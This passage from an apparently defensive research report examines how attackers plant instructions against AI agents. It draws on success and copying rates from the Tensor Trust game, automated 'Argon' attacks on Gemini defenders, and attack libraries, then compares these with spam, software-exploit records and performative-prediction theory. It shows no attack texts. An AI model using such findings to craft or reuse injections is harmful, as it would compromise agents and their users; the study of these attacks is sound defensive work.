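The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. The usual safety filters might stop a member of the public from using Argon this way, but Kurakin and colleagues ran the Gemini attackers without them. They also switched off the Gemini defenders' protections outside the model. Anyone can run the three Chinese models without a developer's filters, but these models, used as attackers, broke Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts.

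The researchers also tested the value of keeping a library of successful attacks. When Argon attacked with a library that stayed empty, Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 35 scenarios. When Argon could add each success to the library and use it in later scenarios, the defender held out in only 5. With a weaker attacker, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash itself, the library reduced that number from 91 to 61. Reusing successes therefore helps attackers against recent models, but an older game has much better records of whether people do it.

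### Copying in Tensor Trust

Tensor Trust is an online game released in 2023. Each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tries to break into other accounts by submitting text. Players can read every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply and the result. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, and the rest were tests. Of the attacks on other players, 7.9% succeeded.

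Busy players receive and send more attacks, so comparing them with quiet players would exaggerate how much people copy. The researchers instead compared each attack a player received with up to five that the player had not received but that others had sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, but only 0.03% of the matched attacks. Of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, they reused 81% within a day.

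Players seem to have copied attacks that won something, rather than attacks that only looked successful. They reused 0.7% of the attacks that had failed against them and 1.0% of the near-misses, in which the model began by granting access but added other words, so the attacker won nothing. An assistant who did not know what the study was about judged that 98% of a sample of near-miss replies at least partly granted access. After adjusting for differences in the texts, defences and attackers, the researchers could not distinguish the reuse of near-misses from that of ordinary failures.

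Many players also repaired their defences. Owners came back within a week after only 27% of break-ins, but they changed the defence in 78% of those cases. Later attacks that closely resembled the original text succeeded 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards, while their success rate against other players stayed at about 25%. In the 203 break-ins that allowed a direct comparison over the same periods, the attacks' success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the changed defence than against other defenders (95% interval about 13 to 36 points). The repairs seem to have brought unusually weak defences back to roughly the average level without making them immune.

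Reuse came mostly from players who were already attacking. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to copy a successful attack than a failed one, while the difference was 17.4 points for those who had made at least 50 attacks. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six began with a text that someone had used against them.

Players who had received a successful attack and those who had received a failed one were also about equally likely to attack someone in the following week, with probabilities differing by only 0.07 points. In this game, success changed which attacks people used but hardly changed how many people attacked.

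### Using the copying rule in a forecast

Players in Tensor Trust copy attacks in a regular pattern that a developer could measure and put into a model. Roughly 10% of the players an attack beats will use it themselves within a week, compared with about 0.7% of those it fails to beat. If 100 players face an attack that works 52% of the time, about 5.5 of them will reuse it (52 × 0.10 + 48 × 0.007). If a better defence cuts its success rate to 22%, about 2.8 will.

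Such a model can be very sensitive to numbers that the developer doesn't know. Suppose each person who adopts the attack sends it to 20 new players, an invented figure. Each user then produces about 1.1 new users at the higher success rate, so the attack spreads, but about 0.55 at the lower rate, so it dies out. If people send it to 40 players, it spreads even after the repair. Long chains were uncommon in the game itself. Of the 3,896 cases in which a player received a text before first using it, 18% were at least the second step in a chain, and the longest chain ran through seven players.

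Copying also changes the attacks that defenders face. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that texts players had received before first using them made up 8.9% of attacks but 23.2% of successful ones. These texts succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. A developer that tested its agent only on newly written attacks would miss this difference.

People who plant instructions on the open web can rarely see whether someone else's text has worked. This may help explain why Google found so few copies of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published, since publication gave no evidence that anyone could profit from them. Grok's users, by contrast, could see one another's results immediately, and requests peaked within four days. The rule that copying follows visible success fits pranks and protests less well. Khodayari and colleagues found the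 same few templates on many sites, although the people who posted them probably didn't know whether they worked. A developer can reasonably expect attackers to copy what succeeds when they want money and can see results, but has much less reason to expect this in other cases.

Tensor Trust also made copying unusually easy by showing every victim the full text of the attack, whereas a criminal with a working attack might keep it secret so that the developer doesn't fix the weakness. The game's rules encouraged players to attack, they played for virtual money, and nobody risked prosecution. Its models are also old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the defending model in 78% of the attacks on other players. Results from Google DeepMind's attack library suggest that copying would still be worthwhile against newer models, but not that people would copy at the same rate.

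The study was not randomised, and the records don't show whether a player opened an entry. With the fullest set of adjustments, players were 8.8 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful attack they had received than one they had not received. Leaving out pairs of players who attacked each other repeatedly reduces this to 5.4 points. That is still a large effect, because players used only 0.03% of the matched attacks, but a developer shouldn't treat the 10% as a constant.

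These studies measure success or copying once somebody attacks, not how many people choose to attack a new product. In the experiments, the researchers set the number of attackers and how often they would try, while the competition and the game drew people who had come to attack. If a launch attracts ten times as many attackers as the developer expects, and each makes the expected number of attempts, the developer's forecast of the encounter frequency will be about ten times too low, even if its success and copying rates are correct.

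## Longer records from spam filtering and software vulnerabilities

Records from email and ordinary software show how often people choose to attack when no researcher has recruited them or limited their attempts. Spam is the closer parallel to planted instructions, because it is also text that people send in bulk to whatever will read it. The records of software flaws have better dates, because a public catalogue lists when each flaw became known.

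### How much the share of spam varied

Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, objected to training and testing filters on a fixed proportion of spam. To estimate how the real proportion varied, he combined one person's spam from 2002, about 146 messages a week, with his own saved legitimate mail, about 12 messages a week. The weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99%. In another user's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% over one month.

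The number of spam messages per legitimate one therefore varied about 50-fold in the first case and 19-fold in the second. The first figure is less reliable, because the two kinds of mail were collected from different people and Fawcett counted only the legitimate messages he had kept. Some of the variation also came from changes in legitimate mail. A typical week had only 12 legitimate messages, so a quiet week at work would raise the share of spam even if the amount of spam stayed the same.

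Fawcett also calculated whether such changes affect the choice of filter. If *p* is the share of spam, the importance of catching spam, relative to all possible errors, is

*p* × cost of a missed spam / (*p* × cost of a missed spam + (1 − *p*) × cost of a lost legitimate message)

If losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting a spam message through, this quantity ranged from 0.04 to 0.47 within that month. The best filter at the low end is one that almost never loses legitimate mail, but missed spam matters nearly as much at the high end, so a different filter could be better there. Fawcett concluded that "no fixed prior will be correct", where the prior is the share of spam that the filter's designer assumes.

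In 2002 many unprotected mail servers came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China, and spammers used them to send far more mail. This resembles the malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, since the spammers already had a method and only needed somewhere to use it. Individual spam campaigns could be much shorter than this surge. Advertisements for playing cards showing wanted Iraqi officials flooded inboxes in April 2003 and quickly subsided.

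Fawcett suggested tracking the share with an average that gives recent data more weight, but such an average lags behind sudden changes. If the latest week makes up 30% of the average and the true frequency jumps from 2 to 40 in 100,000, the estimate reaches about 13 after one week and 31 after four, when a short campaign could already be over.

### Which spam techniques died out

In 2006 Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied three years of spam with SpamAssassin, a free filter that checks messages for hundreds of known tricks, such as misspelling "Viagra". They tracked how often each of 495 tests matched. Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, report that 236 of the techniques (48%) died out or nearly did, 64 (13%) persisted, and 195 (39%) fluctuated or showed a mixed pattern.

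Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 messages from July 2003 to August 2007. They classed 51% of techniques as extinct, 31% as persistent and 18% as mixed. The 51% figure is approximate, because their definition of extinction includes techniques that hardly appeared in the first place and they had to devise their own sorting rules when Pu and Webb had not published theirs. Neither study shows that filters caused techniques to die out.

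Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 to look for the effect of filters. Most techniques became rarer after a release began to detect them. Subject lines written entirely in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1%. But messages from computers that identify themselves by a string of numbers rose from 2% to 9%. This may be because a spammer can rewrite a subject line in seconds, whereas names like these are typical of hijacked home computers, which are harder to replace.

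The time that techniques lasted varied from about a year to more than five:

- The release of January 2007 was the best of the six at recognising more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.
- Hiding words with web-page code became common in 2003 and declined slowly from the end of that year. SpamAssassin began to detect it only in 2004, so other filters or a change of fashion must have started the decline.
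- Illegal characters in subject lines became rarer for a while after SpamAssassin began to detect them in 2003, then more common. They declined again only after 2008.

Old techniques also came back. Spam that the 2007 release recognised best became more common again in 2010, after the 2009 release had dropped 253 older rules. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers noticed the rules were gone. A developer that removes an old attack from its training mix because the attack has become rare could give attackers a similar opportunity.

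Spam as a whole changed more slowly than these examples suggest. Calais Guerra and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis of 2,500 messages in which features that were stable over time accounted for 70% of the variation between messages, and features that changed for 16%. They also found messages from several "generations" in every year, probably because some spammers kept using old software. Models with a single adversary who always makes the best reply, such as the spam-filter game Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004, leave out this mixture of generations.

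### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

A software vulnerability is a programming mistake that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as run commands on someone else's computer. Most attacks on a vulnerability come after its disclosure, but some attackers find it before then. Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks before and after disclosure in *Before We Knew It* (2012), using data from 11 million Windows computers whose owners used Symantec's security software and had agreed to share records.

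The researchers started with flaws that were already public and identified the malicious files that exploited them. They then searched old download records, which covered both harmless and malicious programs, for each file's first appearance. If a file had appeared before the flaw's disclosure, somebody had been using the flaw in secret. They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011. The secret attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, and 312 days on average.

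After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files by a factor of 183 to 85,000.

These factors are hard to interpret. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards, so part of the change could come from the switch in measurement. The starting numbers were also often tiny. For half of the 18 flaws, attacks had reached at most 12 computers in the sample before disclosure, and a rise from 3 attacks to 30,000 is a ten-thousandfold increase. The spread of an attack could also have led to disclosure, because a spreading attack is more likely to be noticed. The method selects flaws that attackers were already using, so it can't show what happens when a typical flaw becomes public.

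Secret attacks were also concentrated in a few flaws. Before disclosure, attacks using three of the 18 flaws had reached about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million computers. The counts for the other fifteen add up to 236. The average of over 100,000 computers per flaw is therefore not typical of either group.

Public records can make attackers look faster than they were. For four of the flaws, vulnerability databases recorded exploit code becoming public within a day of disclosure, but attackers had already been using those flaws for at least eight months. Some attackers also seem to anticipate disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras mention that somebody sent a file used in the 2011 attack on the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to use the flaw while it still worked.

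Publishing a software flaw resembles releasing an agent in some ways. Many people learn about an opportunity on the same day and can use it without having to find it themselves. Attackers also have a reason to act quickly, before defenders respond.

But disclosure reveals a weakness in software that millions may already be using, while a new agent begins with few users and, usually, no published method of attacking it. The later publication of a working attack on the agent is a closer match to disclosure. Even if releasing an agent raised attacks a thousandfold, a developer could not apply that factor, because nobody had yet attacked the product and there would be no earlier frequency to multiply.

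### How soon attackers use a new flaw

The most detailed recent figures come from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and lists flaws with evidence of real attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws for which such evidence first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median delay between a flaw's publication and the first evidence was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. The table uses the full breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

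| Delay after publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (attacked by the day of publication) | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |

Although the median fell, the share of these flaws attacked within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at 38.0% in 2025 and 38.6% in early 2026. The median fell because more first attacks came between one month and one year after publication, and fewer came later. An increase in recent flaws would have this effect even if attackers had not sped up, and the number of newly published flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months.

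The share attacked by the day of publication has no steady trend either. According to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), it was 23.6% in 2024, rose in 2025 and then fell again. The publication date is also an imperfect measure of when attackers could have learned of a flaw. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that flaws can also become public through advisories (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

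Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports a much shorter delay. The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of exploited flaws was 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5 in 2024. Rapid7, another security company, concentrates on severe, newly disclosed flaws. If the median covers only those, it leaves out the long delays that make up much of VulnCheck's data. Neither company's median measures the time until a typical flaw is attacked, since both include only flaws that attackers eventually used.

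### Most known flaws are never attacked

In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list was 1.4% of the number of newly published flaws. Rapid7 reports 0.8% for severe flaws in 2025. VulnCheck's percentage is only a rough guide to the share of flaws that attackers will ever use, because many of the exploited flaws were published years earlier, when there were fewer new flaws each year. The share exploited quickly is easier to estimate. Of roughly 35,000 flaws published in early 2026, about 200, or 0.6%, had evidence of attacks within 31 days.

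These shares would be higher if researchers detected every attack, and attackers will exploit some of the unused flaws later. More than a third of the flaws first exploited in 2025 had been public for over a year. Still, the figures are strong evidence that attackers won't use every opening they learn about.

The recent surge in published flaws provides a better test. New flaws increased by 45%, but newly exploited ones increased by only 10%, and the number exploited within 31 days stayed close to the comparable counts for 2024 and 2025. Garrity also tracked 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall ratio. At least in the short run, attackers' time and interest seem to limit attacks more than the number of flaws does, so an agent with twice as many weaknesses would not necessarily face twice as many attacks.

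Attackers also favour some products. A third of the newly exploited flaws were in software for managing websites, many of them in add-ons for WordPress. Part of this concentration may reflect where people look, since two companies that specialise in WordPress security, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report 90 of the 495 flaws.

Of the 495 flaws, 28 were in AI products, including OpenClaw and Langflow, a tool for building agents. Attackers broke into VulnCheck's deliberately vulnerable computers through Langflow, stole passwords and keys, and installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

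### Forecasting attacks one month ahead

Since 2021, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) has forecast which software flaws attackers will exploit. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores. Every day, EPSS estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit each flaw in the public catalogue within the next 30 days. If the scores are accurate, attackers will try to exploit about 20 of every 1,000 flaws scored at 2%.

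A machine-learning model calculates the scores from a flaw's age, type and severity, the software's manufacturer, and signs that attackers and researchers are interested in the flaw. These signs include public attack code, online discussion, and the flaw's appearance in hacking tools or scanners. The model learns how to combine all these inputs by training on attacks that security companies' sensors have recorded.

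In a 2023 paper on the system's third version, Jay Jacobs and colleagues reported how accurately it predicted attacks that came after its training data. When they flagged every flaw with a score of at least 36%, attackers used 78.5% of the flagged flaws within 30 days, and these made up 67.8% of all the flaws attacked in that time. At those rates, if attackers used 1,000 flaws in a month, the system would flag 678 of them, miss 322, and flag about 186 others that attackers did not use.

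This is far better than guessing, since only a small share of flaws are attacked in any month. But the test counts only attacks that the sensors detect, so it provides little evidence about secret attacks on a few chosen victims. Many of the correct forecasts are probably that attacks already under way will continue, which is easier to predict than a first attack.

EPSS scores change daily as new information arrives, and the developers replaced the model in 2022, 2023 and 2025. On the day a flaw is published, some of the most useful inputs, such as public attack code or the flaw's inclusion in a hacking tool, may not exist yet. EPSS therefore shows that defenders can forecast attackers' choices over short periods once they have relevant data. The attacks it forecasts are frequent and hit many similar targets, but experts still dispute whether probabilities can usefully describe terrorists'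 choices.

### Applying the records to AI agents

Attacks on agents will probably also concentrate on a few targets, as ClawHavoc did on OpenClaw's store, which makes an average hard to use. Suppose a new agent has a 95% chance of encountering planted instructions in 2 of every 100,000 sessions and a 5% chance of an outbreak that raises this to 400. The expected frequency is about 22 in 100,000. Training on that number gives the instructions 11 times too much weight if there is no outbreak, and about one-eighteenth of the correct weight if there is one.

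Most software flaws that attackers eventually use have no recorded attack in the first month, so a quiet month after an agent's launch is weak evidence that attackers have lost interest. If somebody publishes a working method, others could copy it, and attacks could rise much faster than they did after launch. Bilge and Dumitras measured growth in attacks after flaws were disclosed, which fits the copying in Tensor Trust, where players reused attacks that had beaten them.

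The 1.4% figure is a poor estimate of the share of an agent's weaknesses that attackers will use. Exploiting a software flaw often takes specialised code, while anyone who can write a sentence can try to plant an instruction. Attackers may therefore try more of an agent's weaknesses, although unskilled attackers may fail more often. Spam shows how common abuse can become when messages cost almost nothing to send and land directly in front of the reader. An agent that reads a mailbox is exposed in the same way, except to messages that the mail provider filters out.

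A patch removes a particular programming mistake from every computer that installs it, but no known update makes a language model immune to planted instructions. Retraining lowers the success rate, and attackers can reword instructions that no longer work, as spammers did with their messages. But a company that runs an agent on its own servers can update it for all users at once, while software makers often have to wait for customers to install a patch. More than half of the antivirus signatures for the flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied were still detecting attacks when the study ended, up to four years after disclosure.

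EPSS can score a flaw on its first day because it was trained on many thousands of earlier flaws with similar features. Agent launches are far fewer and differ more from one another. Developers could pool their records of attacks on all their agents and watch for the same kinds of warning, such as a published attack or a new add-on store that criminals can upload to. Within weeks of a launch, they might then be able to forecast the coming month, but that would be too late to change the training mix used for the launched agent.

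## Mathematical models of adversaries who react to a deployed model

A developer with too few past launches to learn from can try to predict attackers' behaviour from their incentives. Theorists have done this for spammers, loan applicants and others who adapt to a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. They specify what an attacker gains from success and loses by making each change, then calculate the attacker's best response to a given defence.

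### A spammer who pays for every word

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a spam filter and a single spammer. In one version, the spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 unit for each harmless word added to disguise it. The filter's owner gains 1 unit for each message sorted correctly, loses 1 for each spam message let through, and loses 10 or more for each legitimate message blocked.

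The spammer's best response is to find the cheapest disguise that works and use it if it costs less than the gain. If *W*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of turning message *x* into *x′*, and Δ*U* is the gain from getting it delivered, the spammer sends *x′* when

*W*(*x*, *x′*) < Δ*U*

For each incoming message, the filter's owner then works out which spam messages the spammer would have changed into that message, and counts the probabilities of those originals towards the chance that it is spam.

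Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the original spam messages and all 481 after a simulated spammer added words. A filter designed to account for this reaction missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. But the spammer followed exactly the rule the researchers had built into the filter. They also assumed that each side knows the other's gains and losses and that the spammer knows how the filter works, which they admit is unlikely in practice.

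When both sides kept adapting, the game never settled. The spammer added words that the filter associated with legitimate mail. Once the filter had learned from that spam, it no longer associated those words with legitimate mail, so the spammer stopped using them. Because the next round of spam didn't contain them, the filter associated them with legitimate mail again, and its performance alternated between two levels.

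### Defenders who commit first

A developer has to release an agent before attackers can respond to it, as in a Stackelberg game, where one player commits first and the other responds. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the first player Jury and the second Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each case. Contestant can change a case *x* into *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* with the highest value of *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to judge each case as it was before the change.

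One of their examples is a school that predicts pupils' success from the number of books at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants to admit families with more than 100 books and that, at 0.04 units per book, a family will buy extra books to get in only if it needs fewer than 50. If the school sets the threshold at 100, any family that started with more than 50 books can get in. A threshold of 150 admits only families that started with more than 100, as the school intended. But if books cost half as much as the school believed, families that started with more than 50 can reach 150 too.

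Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple structure like this one. For costs in general, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method. In experiments on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one even when their model of the spammers' costs was quite inaccurate.

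Planted instructions fit the books example poorly, because rewording a sentence takes almost no effort. If an attacker can easily turn any hostile text into text that the classifier accepts, moving the threshold doesn't help. But the attacker can't easily change the purpose of the instruction. Stealing money still requires getting it to the thief, so a defender may do better to check the payment than the wording.

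In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) model an email sender who sees the filter and then alters messages to reduce the sender's own costs, which include a penalty for large alterations. They don't assume that the sender wants to do as much damage as possible, because a fraudster's profit doesn't exactly equal the email provider's loss. They also reject the Nash equilibrium, in which both sides choose at once and neither gains by changing alone, because an attacker who can probe the filter can learn how it behaves before choosing.

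Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old mail and tested them on mail from the following months or years. Their best version did significantly better than a standard filter (a support vector machine) in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It also beat a version built for the most harmful possible sender, by 48 to 9. Using real messages makes the test more convincing than one with a simulated spammer, but the senders had never seen the filters. The test therefore shows that preparing for altered messages helps against spam as it changes over time, but it can't show that the researchers predicted a reaction to their own filter.

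The games differ in what each side knows:

| Game | What the defender knows | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | The attacker's costs and gains, and a sample of unaltered mail | The filter, and the defender's costs and gains |
| Hardt and colleagues, full information | The cost of every change, the population, and the right answer for every case | The same, plus the published classifier |
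| Hardt and colleagues, learning from examples | The cost of every change, and a sample of correctly labelled cases | The cost of every change, and the published classifier |
| Brückner and Scheffer | The attacker's cost function, and a sample of past mail | The filter |

Companies that sell agents rarely publish the models behind them, so attackers know less than the table suggests. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and showed how an attacker could reverse-engineer a simple classifier well enough to attack it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that people who can't see a classifier respond to their own estimate of it, so a defender who expects them to respond to the real one can make serious errors. For example, someone attacking a new agent may be responding mainly to a news story about it.

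A more basic limitation for a training mix is that the games in Dalvi and colleagues, Hardt and colleagues, and Brückner and Scheffer all keep the share of hostile cases fixed. Their attackers disguise the same messages better or worse, but nobody starts attacking because the target has become more valuable, and nobody gives up. The games can therefore help forecast attack success rates, but not changes in encounter frequency.

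### Letting the data depend on the model

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) left out the list of costs and gains. They assume only that deploying a model with parameters θ produces data with some distribution *D*(θ). This distribution can include how often each kind of case occurs, so it can describe reflexive adversaries, whose behaviour depends on the deployed model and on what its defenders do. The reaction function for a hazardous situation is the part of *D*(θ) that gives that situation's frequency. Perdomo and colleagues generally expect the developer not to know *D*.

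Let *R*(θ, φ) be the average loss, or error, of model φ on the data that deploying θ produces. A model θ is then

- optimal if no other model has a lower value of *R*(θ, θ), so that each candidate faces the data it would itself produce
- stable if no φ gives a lower value of *R*(θ, φ) than θ does, so that every candidate faces the data that θ produces.

A developer who deploys a stable model and retrains on the resulting data gets the same model back. The optimal model, which has the lowest error once deployed, can be a different one. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin that becomes more likely to land heads as the model's forecast of heads rises. In one version, the stable model forecasts 75% and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, although heads come up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 versus 0.188) because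 its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

### Why retraining can settle down

Suppose a developer retrains after every launch, using only the data from that launch. Perdomo and colleagues show that the models approach a single stable point if the reaction is weak enough. Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are a distance *d* apart, their data distributions are at most ε*d* apart.
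- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss. A loss with strong curvature is shaped like a steep bowl, and its lowest point is hard to move.

Take two deployed models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the two retraining problems differ by at most βε*d*. In a bowl with curvature γ, a change of that size moves the lowest point by at most βε*d*/γ. If *G*(θ) is the model that retraining produces after θ, then

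distance between *G*(θ) and *G*(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ′

If ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so each round of retraining brings the two models closer. If θ′ is the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, each round multiplies the other model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ. After ten rounds, at most about 0.1% of the original distance remains if the factor is 0.5, and at most about 35% if it is 0.9.

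*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three conditions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped. Retraining then moves the model's parameter back and forth between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the reaction is.

### Two reactions, one steeper than the other

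In an invented example, a developer sets the training emphasis on planted instructions to the last frequency it measured, in encounters per 100,000 sessions. More emphasis makes the agent harder to fool, so some attackers lose interest. If the last measured frequency was *f*, the next one is

next *f* = 30/(1 + *f*)

Starting from an emphasis of 0, the developer measures 30, 0.97, 15.2, 1.8 and 10.5, and the values eventually settle at 5, since 30/(1 + 5) = 5. With a different group of attackers, the rule might be

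next *f* = 10/(1 + *f*²)

This also has a stable value, 2, because 10/(1 + 4) = 2. But retraining from 0 gives 10, 0.10, 9.90, 0.10 and 9.90, and the values keep alternating. Attacks drop whenever the developer prepares for many of them and return when it relaxes. Even when retraining starts near the stable value, at 2.1, the sequence goes to 1.85, 2.26, 1.63 and 2.73, moving further from 2 each time.

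The reactions differ in how steep they are at the stable value. In the first case, raising the emphasis slightly above 5 lowers the next frequency by 0.83 times as much, so errors shrink. In the second, raising it slightly above 2 lowers the next frequency by 1.6 times as much, so errors grow. The developer minimises the squared error between emphasis and frequency, for which γ and β are equal, so the theorem's threshold is a steepness of 1.

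The theorem requires the reaction's steepness to stay below that threshold everywhere. The first reaction has a steepness of 30 near zero, far above the threshold, but it still settles. Perdomo and colleagues found something similar when they simulated loan applicants who adjust their records to suit a bank's model. Only one of the sensitivities they tried (ε = 0.01) met the condition, but retraining also converged at other small values and failed to converge only at large ones. A developer whose adversaries react weakly enough to meet the condition can therefore expect the process to settle, but if the condition isn't met, cycles may or may not occur.

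Settling can also take too long to be useful. In the first example, the frequency takes 16 rounds to get within 10% of 5 and stay there. With a new model every two months, that is more than two and a half years, and attackers would have to react the same way throughout.

### When matching the frequency is the wrong goal

In the first example, an emphasis of 5 is a perfect forecast, but it may be a poor defence. Suppose each unit of emphasis causes a loss of 1 by reducing usefulness, and each encounter causes a loss of 10. At the stable value, the total loss is 5 + 10 × 5 = 55. An emphasis of 16 would reduce the frequency to about 1.8 and the total loss to about 34.

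The developer in the example would not keep its emphasis at 16, because a measured frequency of 1.8 would seem to show that it was overreacting. It would cut the emphasis, and the attackers would come back. SpamAssassin's developers may have made this mistake when they dropped old rules in 2009. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model, even if a better one exists. In some extreme cases, the stable model is the worst one available.

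### Reactions too steep for a single model

If attackers react too sharply to changes in the model for retraining to settle, a developer might look for the stable point in some other way. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift in proportion to the model. The result concerns models with many parameters, so a developer who knows the reaction function can still solve a one-parameter example.

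*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) changes the retraining rule instead. It found that retraining converges in more cases when it uses data from earlier launches as well as the latest one. In the second example, a developer that sets the emphasis to the average of all its measurements so far would use 10, 5.0, 3.5, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.3, and continue towards 2. But this average lags behind sudden changes even more than Fawcett's. After twenty measurements of 2, a jump to 40 would raise the average only to 3.8.

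Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a much more general result about rules of this kind, with no limit on how strongly or abruptly people react. If the developer's retraining rule does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done on the same data, choosing at random among all the models it has produced is approximately stable. Retraining on all past data meets this condition when the loss is strongly convex, and the remaining error after *T* rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *T*)/*T*.

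Each round requires a new deployment, and a company can't launch hundreds of agents to reach a stable mixture. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo describe a method that needs exponentially fewer deployments. They aim to reduce deployments because, they argue, a new one often costs far more than collecting more data.

A random mixture also suits some hazards better than others. The theory assumes that each round's data come from people responding to the particular model then in use. As with a staggered release, that could be roughly true of opportunistic misusers but not of people who plant instructions on web pages, because every version can read those pages.

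### How agents break the assumptions

The loss of a large language model is not convex in its billions of parameters, so the original theorem doesn't apply to retraining the whole model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) lets the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more realistic for agents, because attackers see an agent's behavior but not its weights. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) derives conditions for stability in another family of models. A developer could also apply the theory only to the training mix, as the examples above do with a single number, though a real mix may have a few dozen. It is not known whether an agent's harm is a well-behaved function of its mix, and finding out would take many training runs.

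Real reactions also take time, while Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. In the Grok case, the frequency rose and fell while the model apparently stayed the same. In a model that Farina and Perdomo attribute to Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, only part of the population responds in each period:

data now = (1 − α) × data in the last period + α × *D*(θ)

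This model suits planted text, which accumulates and disappears gradually. If α is 0.1 and a launch will eventually raise the frequency from 2 to 10, the first measurement after launch will be 2.8. A developer that took this for the full reaction would greatly underestimate it, and even after ten periods the frequency would be only about 7.2. Slow reactions do help by damping cycles. In the second example, retraining settles at 2 if half of the attackers respond in each round.

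Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to data that depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. But they compare the developer's models only with how a fixed model would have scored on the data that actually occurred, and attackers might have behaved differently if the developer had deployed that fixed model. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) uses a more demanding measure, Stackelberg regret, which accounts for this difference in behavior. A developer needs many rounds of observing how people respond to learn to do well by that measure.

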